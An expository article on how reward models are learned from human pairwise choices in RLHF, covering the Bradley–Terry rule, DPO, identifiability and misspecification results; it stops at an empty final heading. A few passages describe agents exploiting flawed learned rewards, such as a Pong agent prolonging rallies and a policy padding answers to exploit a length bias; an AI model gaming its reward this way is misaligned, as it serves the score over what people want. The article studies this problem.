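# Learning human preferences from choices: reward models, how they are validated, and what controlled human data can add

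## How a reward model is learned from choices

A reward model is a function that takes an option, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, and returns a number meant to track how much people would favour it. Developers fit the function to records of people choosing between options. They then use its scores to pick among an existing AI system's outputs, or to train a system to produce outputs that score well. Fitting a reward model to human choices and then training a system on its scores is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

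In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to favour the actions with higher rewards. This works when somebody can write a formula for the reward, as with points in a video game. Nobody has a formula for how clear an explanation is or how kind its tone is, so developers ask people to judge, mostly by making comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

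### From one choice to a score

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert shows his students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by ChatGPT, and asks which is better. Suppose an annotator, someone paid to make such judgements, picks poem A over poem B. The resulting item of choice data includes the prompt, the two poems, and which poem won. It doesn't include a score, a reason, or whether the annotator found the decision easy or chose almost at random.

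To compute scores from the record of picks, a developer has to assume how the value a person puts on each poem affects which one they pick. The choice rule is that assumption written as a formula for the probability of each pick. The reward model is the learned function that gives each poem its score. The policy is the system that acts or answers, here the language model that writes the poems, which training will eventually change.

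Papers use the phrase "preference model" for two different things. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), it means the choice rule, the formula that gives the probability of one option being preferred to another. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), it means the trained network whose scores serve as rewards. *WorldPM* (2025) treats "reward modeling" and "preference modeling" as interchangeable. "The preference model is wrong" can therefore mean that people do not choose in the way the formula assumes, or that the network has learned bad scores. These problems have different remedies, and calling the formula the "choice rule" and the network the "reward model" keeps them distinct.

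Nearly all of this work uses the same choice rule, the Bradley–Terry model. If poem A has score $r_A$ and poem B has score $r_B$, the probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability that A is chosen is 50%. As A's score rises further above the other, that probability approaches 100% without reaching it.

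Suppose many annotators see the two poems and 75% of them pick A. The odds are 75 to 25, or three to one. In the formula, the score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so $r_A - r_B = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also describes the difference between two rewards as the log odds that a labeler will prefer one response to the other.

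Only the gap matters. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 101.10 and 100, so developers fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, shifted their scores so that answers written by their own labelers averaged zero. (Choices can leave more than the zero point open, depending on the task and the choice rule.)

The formula also makes predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. If 75% of people prefer A to B, and 75% prefer B to a third poem C, the score gaps add up to about 2.20 and the model predicts that 90% will prefer A to C. This is a large part of its appeal, since a modest number of comparisons can place many options on one scale. It is also a strong assumption, because if the observed rate for A against C were 70%, no three scores would fit all three percentages.

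Fitting means adjusting the scores until the observed picks become as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise the cross-entropy loss, which adds up, over all recorded choices, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the pick the person in fact made:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that won and $y_l$ the answer that lost. In the goldfish case, where A gets three picks in four, a gap of zero gives an average loss of 0.69 per choice. A gap of 1.10 lowers it to 0.56, the lowest value possible. A gap of 3 predicts that 95% will choose A, and the loss rises to 0.80, higher than with a gap of zero, because the model gave only a 5% probability to the answer a quarter of annotators picked. The loss therefore pushes the model to match the observed rates, and it penalizes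 overconfidence as well as error.

Real data sets seldom contain a hundred verdicts on the same two poems, and often contain only one. The reward model can still estimate the 75% because it is a neural network that computes each score from the text, with the same parameters for every prompt. Choices between thousands of other answers therefore also affect the scores of these two poems, and the 75% is an estimate from similar cases rather than an observed frequency.

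### What the formula assumes about people

One common justification for the Bradley–Terry formula is the random-utility reading. Each option has a stable value for the person, and on each occasion some noise disturbs it: a lapse of attention, a passing mood, a line that happens to catch the eye. The person picks whichever option has the higher value plus noise at that moment,

$$U_A = r_A + \varepsilon_A, \qquad U_B = r_B + \varepsilon_B, \qquad \text{pick } A \text{ if } U_A > U_B .$$

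The noise changes the outcome more often when the stable values are closer together, so the choice rate carries information about the distance between them.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea in 1927 for judgements such as which of two weights feels heavier, with normally distributed noise. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952 as a statistical method for ranking items from paired comparisons (Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same formula for tournaments in the 1920s). In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived it without mentioning noise. He assumed that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available, and showed that each option must then have a fixed positive weight, with people choosing in proportion to the weights. If each weight is written as $e^{r}$, Luce's rule for two options is the Bradley–Terry formula. Daniel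 McFadden's work of 1974 gave economists a way to apply these ideas to real decisions, such as how people travel to work. If the noise terms are independent draws from the extreme-value distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape, then a person who always takes the option with the highest value plus noise will choose at exactly the rates Luce described. Knox and colleagues note that economics and psychology know the general form as the Luce–Shepard choice rule.

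Another tradition in economics, revealed preference, starts from choices and does not assume hidden values. In its strict version, saying that someone prefers A to B means only that they take A when B is also available. Economists can then test whether a person's choices are consistent enough to fit a single ranking. If someone takes A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday, with nothing else changed, the choices are inconsistent under the strict theory unless the person is indifferent. Under random utility, such reversals are expected. For example, someone who picks A 75% of the time will make different choices on two independent occasions 37.5% of the time.

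From the same records of choices, revealed preference yields an order of the options, while random utility also yields the distances between them. It infers those distances from how often people make choices that revealed preference would treat as inconsistent. Reward modelling needs the distances because reinforcement learning trades off a little more of one thing against a little less of another. But inferring them this way assumes that people choose less consistently when their preference is weaker, which the choices alone do not establish. A person who cares only slightly which poem wins, but never slips, would pick A every time, and the fitted gap would be enormous. Among the known limits of utility theory, Lambert lists Amartya Sen's 1973 objection that choice and preference are different things and that a theory equating them leaves out too much. RLHF avoids equating them in principle,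 since it posits a value behind the choice, but it still has to infer that value from the choice alone.

### From video clips to language models

Christiano and colleagues applied this statistical approach to deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a large neural network, using simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, marked them as equally good, or said that they could not be compared. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs that the person could not compare. A clip's score was its partial return, the sum of the rewards that the model predicted for each moment in it. Knox and colleagues later examined whether people judge clips this way. While the agent trained against the current reward model, people compared new clips of its behaviour and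 the reward model was updated on their answers.

The researchers made one telling change to the choice rule. They assumed that on any comparison there is a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Their reason was that people make mistakes at some constant rate, which does not shrink to nothing when the right answer is obvious. The formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + 0.05,$$

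and the predicted probability now stays between 5% and 95% however large the gap. Under the plain formula, one slip of the finger on a pair with a gap of 6 adds about 6 to the loss, and the network will distort other scores to bring that down. With the 10% allowance the same slip adds about 3, and no slip can ever add more. The change also alters what ordinary data mean. A 75% choice rate now implies a gap of $\ln 3.5$, about 1.25, where the plain rule gave 1.10. The records are identical and the inferred values differ, purely because of an assumption about error that the researchers applied alike to every rater and every pair.

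With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots performed almost as well as robots trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, from about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most of the seven games, but the one playing Qbert never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

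The agent performed poorly when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a failure that matters for later work. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips. The agent then moved into situations those clips did not cover, and maximised the reward predicted by this incomplete model.

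Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to language models when they trained a family of models called InstructGPT, and many others have followed their pipeline. About 40 contractors did the labelling. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, labellers write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and a pretrained language model learns to imitate them. In the second step, reward modelling, the language model produces several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a labeller ranks between four and nine of them. Each ranking yields between six pairs (for four answers) and 36 (for nine). The reward model is a language model whose last layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number, and it trains on those pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfitted after one pass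 through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy receives a prompt, writes an answer, gets a score from the reward model and adjusts. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new policy's output probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty exists because the reward model is only reliable near the kind of text it was trained on. In the goldfish example, this is the point at which the policy writes a new poem, the reward model scores it, and similar poems become more or less likely. No annotator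 reads the new poem.

The labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Two training labelers agreed on a comparison only about 73% of the time, so in practice a choice rule for data like these has to allow for disagreement.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic skipped the labeler-written demonstrations, and in one set of experiments they updated the reward model and the policy about once a week with new comparisons. In some conversations, their crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply. In others, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, while a model trained on both could judge both. A reward model therefore reflects the question its annotators answered, which may be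 narrower than what people want overall.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), on DeepMind's Sparrow system, used reward models both to train the policy and to re-rank candidate answers when the system was in use, so that the user saw the one with the best score. Sparrow's raters could also mark every option as bad, which the training loss treated as a win for an imaginary extra option with a score of zero. This fixes a weakness of pure comparisons, which can't distinguish the better of two terrible answers from the better of two excellent ones.

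### The same choice rule without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and still optimise the same objective. Their derivation starts from the penalised objective above. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises it has a known form: take the reference policy and multiply the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, this expresses the reward through the policy,

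$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. That factor is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on the recorded pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

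Each step makes the winning answer more likely and the losing one less likely, and the step is larger where the policy currently has the two in the wrong order. To represent the 75% preference for poem A with $\beta$ at 1, the policy must make the ratio of A's probability to B's three times what it is under the reference. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, so a small $\beta$ lets even a moderate preference change the output greatly. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did as well as standard RLHF or better. It is simpler to run, but it makes the same assumption about people, because the cancellation it relies on is a property of the Bradley–Terry family. If that rule misdescribes how annotators choose, the error goes directly into the policy, with no separate reward model to inspect.

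### Where learned rewards remain in use

Since these methods appeared, developers have found a cheaper signal for some tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests. This requires no annotator and no choice rule. In an undated lecture that refers to events of 2026, Lambert says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer to check, such as when judging which poem is better or which tone is kinder.

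*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests that division of labour experimentally. The study used one training recipe throughout and separately varied the training prompts and whether the reward came from a verifier or a reward model. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics problems with a verifier. On open-ended tasks, gains required a reward model and grew as the prompts became more open-ended, while gains from a verifier levelled off whatever the prompts. The experiments covered only single replies without extended reasoning, so the findings may not apply to agents that work through long tasks. The open-ended gains were also measured by judges that, like the reward models, reflect the preferences in their training data. Some of the advantage could therefore come from preferences that the judges and reward models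 share, though the result held across several of each.

AI feedback changes only the source of the choices. Rafailov and colleagues describe people writing a rubric, which a language model then applies to produce the comparisons. Developers can also build pairs automatically. In Lambert's example, they sample one answer with an instruction to write in lower case and another without it, then record the compliant answer as the winner. Lambert reports that the usual practice with pairwise data is still to reduce each judgement to a winner and a loser and train with the Bradley–Terry loss. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much of the data behind the leading commercial models now comes from people. Industrial RLHF is closed, as Lambert points out, and the link from the developer's instructions, through the data, to the finished model's behaviour is largely unaudited.

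When the comparisons come from people, trusting the trained policy in the goldfish poem example requires three assumptions. The first is that the annotator's pick expresses a preference that would survive a second look or a different screen layout, rather than a guess made to finish the task. The second is that the choice rule is roughly right about how preferences turn into picks, since the same 75% becomes a gap of 1.10 or 1.25 depending on what the developer assumes about error. The third is that the learned function holds on new cases, especially the poems the policy will write once it is optimized for the score.

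## What choices cannot reveal, and what a wrong choice rule costs

Many reward functions would fit the data equally well even if every annotator chose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes and a developer could collect unlimited comparisons. Researchers call a reward function identifiable if unlimited data would single it out, apart from differences that do not matter. Which differences matter depends on how the developer uses the scores.

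### What perfect Bradley–Terry data leave open

Since only the gaps between scores matter, the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt separately. A developer can add any constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt, and a different constant for every other prompt, without changing any predicted choice.

This is harmless for the main uses of a reward model. The constant does not change the ranking of answers to the same prompt, so the top-ranked candidate stays the same. In reinforcement learning, it adds the same amount to the reward for every reply to that prompt, so the best policy does not change either.

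The constant does matter when somebody compares scores across prompts. If a goldfish poem scores 2 and an answer about income tax scores 1, the comparisons don't show that the poem is better, even when each is judged relative to other answers to the same prompt. The scores depend on how the network happened to generalise. A developer who discards every answer that scores below zero, whatever the prompt, relies on constants that the data didn't fix. Sparrow's imaginary extra option, which has a score of zero, does fix them if raters mean the same thing by "bad" on every prompt.

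The data also leave the scale of the rewards open. Suppose $\lambda$ measures how consistently a person follows their own rewards:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(\lambda\,(r_A-r_B)\big).$$

Only the product of $\lambda$ and the gap affects the choices. A 75% choice rate could come from a gap of 1.10 and a $\lambda$ of 1, or from a gap of 2.20 and a person half as consistent. Developers usually set $\lambda$ to 1, which measures reward in units of noise. If the noise is the same everywhere, this setting has little effect, because doubling all the scores changes the trained policy in the same way as halving the KL penalty, which developers tune anyway.

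Noise that varies across tasks distorts the fitted rewards. Suppose an annotator judges poems with a $\lambda$ of 1 and legal answers, which are harder to read, with a $\lambda$ of 0.5. If the true gap is 1.10 in both cases, the annotator picks the better poem 75% of the time but the better legal answer only 63% of the time. The fitted gap for legal answers is therefore 0.55, and a policy trained on the fitted model will give legal quality half the weight that the annotator does.

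### Which ambiguities are harmless

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether ambiguity about the reward function matters. It treats a source of data as a function that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce. If several reward functions produce the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish between them. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all of those reward functions lead to the same result. Not knowing the constant added to the rewards for each prompt is therefore harmless when training a policy, but not when ranking answers across prompts, because the constants can change the ranking.

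Their theorems concern an agent that moves through a series of states and collects some reward at each step. Suppose people compare complete trajectories, from a starting state onwards, and choose by the Bradley–Terry rule applied to total reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited choices then fix the reward function except for steps that can never occur and for a change known as potential shaping. To shape a reward, attach any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and add

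$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Along a trajectory each added term cancels against the next, and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. In the theorem people can compare trajectories with different starting states, which forces $\Phi$ to be equal at all of them. Comparisons in RLHF nearly always share a prompt, so each prompt keeps a constant of its own. (Knox and colleagues have separate theorems for short segments.)

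Skalse and colleagues also make the contrast between revealed preference and random utility precise. They show that comparisons by a person who never errs determine the reward less fully than comparisons by a noisy one, because error-free comparisons give only the order of the outcomes, not the distances between their rewards. Those distances matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, and a policy has to choose between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. The better choice depends on whether B's reward is closer to A's or to C's. Skalse and colleagues stress that recovering distances from noisy choices depends heavily on the assumed shape of the noise and on infinite data. Choices between gambles could also reveal distances, but this requires assuming that people value gambles by their average reward, and behavioural economists have collected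 a good deal of evidence against that assumption.

A harmless ambiguity can also become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for X and 0 for Y has the same average as the reverse, so a person would behave identically under either reward. But if the action always leads to X in a new environment, it earns 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from demonstrations can be essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's dynamics differ from the old. Comparisons of trajectories reduce this problem because the person sees whether X or Y happened, but they don't determine rewards for steps that were impossible in the first environment. Combining types of data helps only where their ambiguities differ, and within one environment most types have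 similar ambiguities. Skalse and colleagues think data from several environments is more promising.

### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

All of this assumes that the choice rule is known and correct. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes every bias and error. A choice rule is a planner for the special case of picking from a set. They then suppose that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation could add nothing.

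An annotator who keeps picking poem A may want good poems and be good at choosing them. She may instead want bad poems but always pick the one she wants least. Or she may want nothing, and her planner, the rule that turns a reward into choices, is just a list of picks. Armstrong and Mindermann write these cases as $(p,R)$, $(-p,-R)$ and $(p_\pi,0)$, where $-p$ is a planner that treats any reward as $p$ would treat its negative, and $p_\pi$ outputs the policy $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. All three produce identical behaviour everywhere. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because $p_\pi$ can be paired with every reward function.

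Most of the paper argues that preferring the simplest explanation does not let an observer dismiss perversity and empty habit as contrived. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

1. Running a planner on its reward function yields the policy. A program for any compatible pair is therefore almost a program for the policy, and cannot be much shorter than the shortest one.
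2. The empty-habit pair needs a program for the policy plus a few lines to ignore the reward, which puts it close to the minimum. So does a pair that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does, 0 to everything else, and has a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. Turning $(p,R)$ into $(-p,-R)$ takes two minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't separate what a person wants from its exact opposite.
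4. The true pair is probably longer than the degenerate ones. It has to contain, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay, and why the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. What people count as irrational also varies between cultures and even with the order of questions, so the true split seems to hold information that the behaviour lacks.

The last step is a conjecture, which the authors label as such and support with qualitative arguments. The other steps depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true pair has the shortest code. The simplicity argument still fails if a program's running time is counted as well as its length. The authors also use an existing theorem to show that, whatever an agent does on the person's behalf, some reward function fits everything observed and makes the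 agent fall short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Breaking the tie requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that nobody could deduce from observation, such as which wants are plausible or what counts as a mistake. People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

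The paper gives the example of Alice, who calls with a strong hand in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe his hand is better because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites for that one decision. Inspecting her decision procedure might show which reward she has, if the procedure uses the cards and ignores Bob's behaviour, or the reverse. But the inspector would first have to assume that a variable labelled "cards" represents the cards. Most human observers could tell by watching Alice in other games, but the paper notes that they rely on many normative assumptions.

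The theorem matters less for reward models than its bleak result suggests, at least in the extreme cases. The Bradley–Terry rule makes a strong normative assumption, that people pick the option with the higher reward more often than not. This rules out annotators who usually choose the opposite of what they want and annotators who want nothing. The theorem gives no reason to expect that a reward model will learn the opposite of what people want, but it does show that this protection comes from the rule rather than from the data. Testing the model on new choices can't check this assumption, because every compatible pair of choice rule and reward function predicts those choices equally well.

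The impossibility result is also limited to learning the reward and the planner at the same time from a single stream of data, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Other researchers have tried to learn people's biases in a separate step, with considerable practical difficulty.

### A worked example: half a point for length

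The less extreme splits cause trouble in practice. Suppose that annotators' choices between two answers follow

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(\Delta q+0.5\,\Delta \ell\big),$$

where $\Delta q$ is A's advantage in quality and $\Delta\ell$ is how much longer A is, in hundreds of words. Suppose also that someone has measured quality separately, which is rarely true of real data. With enough comparisons a statistician can then estimate the 0.5 as precisely as anyone likes. Between two equally good answers, people pick the one that is 100 words longer 62% of the time.

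Perhaps annotators like longer answers because they enjoy the detail. The reward is then $q+0.5\ell$, and the choices are unbiased. Or perhaps they care only about quality but take length as a sign of effort when reading quickly. The reward is then $q$, and the planner adds $0.5\ell$ by mistake. More generally, for every number $a$, a reward of $q+a\ell$ with a bias of $(0.5-a)\ell$ gives the same probability for every pair, so it fits every possible data set equally well. With $a=-0.3$, for example, people dislike length, but a bias of $0.8\ell$ hides the dislike. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, since moving a term from the planner to the reward leaves the whole description about as long.

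Which answer is better can depend on whether length is a taste or a bias. Suppose one answer is one point better in quality and the other is 300 words longer. People pick the longer one 62% of the time. If length is a taste, they are right to, because the extra length adds 1.5 points of value and the better quality adds only 1. If it is a bias, the shorter answer is better by one point and most people choose wrongly. Training a policy makes the difference larger. Suppose each extra 100 words of padding lowers quality by 0.2. The standard reward model includes the full 0.5 points per 100 words in the reward, so its score still rises by 0.3 for every 100 words of padding. If length is a bias, the policy keeps padding even though every 100 words lowers the true value by 0.2.

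More comparisons of the same sort, from more people or on more prompts, would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. A developer could instead vary the conditions, for instance by giving annotators more time. If the length effect then dropped to 0.1, the developer could call the other 0.4 a bias only by assuming that people's slower choices are closer to what they want. Most readers would probably grant that assumption, but the data alone can't establish it, because the same drop would appear if annotators liked length at first and grew tired of it on a long reading.

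### When a small error in the rule produces a large error in the reward

No choice rule describes people perfectly, so it matters whether a nearly correct rule yields a nearly correct reward. Most of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a reward function from demonstrations of what a person does over a series of steps. Choosing between two answers is the one-step case.

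Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the assumed model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Their result holds for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any data set, and any tolerance, however small. There is always a possible human who differs from the model by less than the tolerance and whose most likely actions are the observed ones, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half of its maximum possible value. The proof constructs this human by changing the probabilities only in narrow windows around the actions in the data set, so overall behaviour hardly changes. Real biases are not tuned to a data set that has yet to be collected, and Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

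Their good news needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less likely must not become more likely again. With it, the expected squared error in the reward parameters $\theta$ has a simple bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{true behaviour}\,\|\,\text{assumed behaviour}).$$

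Here $\theta^*$ is the true value, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred value, and $c$ measures how sharply behaviour responds to the reward. The divergence is an average over the situations the person actually meets, with the reward at its true value. The bound is proportional to this divergence.

The length example shows how close the bound is to the actual error. The unknown parameter is the reward's weight on length, its true value is 0, and the annotators have a bias of 0.5 towards longer answers. When two equally good answers differ by 100 words, the annotators pick the longer one 62% of the time, while the assumed rule with the true reward gives 50%. The divergence between those rates is 0.0303. If the weight can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5, $c$ is about 0.197 and the bound on the squared error is 0.31. The actual squared error is $0.5^2$, or 0.25. The error is limited, but a modest discrepancy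 in behaviour is enough to make the learned reward favour padding, and more data will not shrink the error.

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence about control, and one with people. Ten volunteers flew a simulated lunar lander and tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, treated that network as the true human, and gradually changed the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot towards the network. As the assumed model got closer to the network, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell, with no sign of a sudden failure. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number and the "human" was a network that only approximated ten people.

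In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which departures from each standard model of behaviour leave the conclusions about reward intact. They use two tests, which are whether the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model of the person | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the full ranking unchanged |
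|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | Ranking not recoverable even without error |
| Boltzmann-rational: better actions are exponentially more likely | Any behaviour in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the likeliest | Only a wrong noise level |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness (maximal causal entropy) | Exactly characterised, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

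The Boltzmann model, which reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two options and one step, tolerates the most error about how people choose. Assuming the wrong noise level does no harm, because it only changes the scale of the reward, which choices don't determine anyway. To find the best policy, it is enough that people choose the best action more often than any other. This condition fails in the length example if length is a bias, because most people then pick the worse answer whenever the better one is one point ahead but 300 words shorter.

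This tolerance doesn't fully carry over to pairwise data, because the theorem concerns a person choosing from all the available actions at once. Suppose answer A beats B and C only 51% of the time each, because its style is so different that people find it hard to compare with the others. B beats C 99% of the time, because C contains an obvious blunder. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their total wins. B's win rates sum to 1.48 and A's to 1.02, so the reward model ranks B first, even though people choose the better option more often than not in every pair.

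None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes (the dynamics). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, as they had presumed in 2022 that it would. They replace the same-or-different test with a distance from 0 to 1, which is zero when two reward functions rank all policies alike. However close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach at least 0.5, and the same holds for the dynamics.

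Potential shaping explains why. If the learner assumes a discount rate of $\gamma_1$, it can add $\gamma_1\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to its reward without affecting the fit. At the true rate $\gamma_2$, that addition leaves $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$ uncancelled. Since $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can outweigh the true reward however small the difference in rates. The problem mainly affects inference from longer behaviour, such as driving, because a comparison between two finished chatbot replies involves no discounting or uncertain dynamics.

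Another theorem in the same paper does apply to single choices. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small disturbance in the observed behaviour can produce an almost maximal error in the inferred reward. Suppose the rewards of A and B differ by 0.001. People pick A 50.025% of the time if A has the higher reward and 49.975% of the time if B does, so a disturbance of 0.05 percentage points reverses the inferred ranking.

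Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the plain distance between reward parameters, which would count those two opposite rewards as nearly identical. They also object that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues concede this in part, having found a simple navigation task that violates it. Both objections seem right. But the worst cases in the later theorem include people whose choices barely respond to the reward, and Skalse and Abate accept that their results might be less severe if they limited the possible reward functions or used a weaker measure of distance. Together, the two papers suggest to a developer that errors in the choice rule do least harm when people choose decisively and the reward has few free parameters. Neither condition is typical when a neural network is trained on subtle differences between fluent answers.

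### Biases that carry information

A bias causes errors when it is unmodelled. If a developer knew that the 0.5 weight on length was a mistake, she could subtract $0.5\ell$ from the fitted score and recover quality exactly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) argue in *Human irrationality* that a known bias can even make behaviour more informative than rational behaviour would be.

In one of their simulations, a learner watches a driver who has to merge into traffic and tries to infer how much she values speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way however much she values speed, so watching her yields only 0.004 of the 1.39 units of information needed to tell the four possible preferences apart. A driver who plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if she values speed enough, and merges if she doesn't. Watching her yields 0.696 units, provided the learner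 knows how short-sighted she is. In simulations on small random tasks, every type of irrationality tested except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some setting at which a correctly informed learner did better than with a fully rational person.

In the same simulations, a learner that treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because her planning doesn't extend to the large one further off. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that she values the two about equally. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did better than the initial guess. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness did less harm than assuming noise.

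This is only partly reassuring for the length example. A developer who knows that length is a bias, but estimates it at 0.3 when it is 0.5, still removes most of the error. But if length is a real preference, subtracting 0.5 creates an error as large as leaving a 0.5 bias uncorrected, in the opposite direction.

Chan and colleagues simulated people because they saw no other way to score the inferences. Researchers can't choose a real volunteer's biases or directly observe the volunteer's true reward. The team notes that asking volunteers what they want doesn't solve the problem, because researchers who are wrong about the biases that shape the answers would still be wrong about what the volunteers want.

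## Whether annotators' answers express stable preferences

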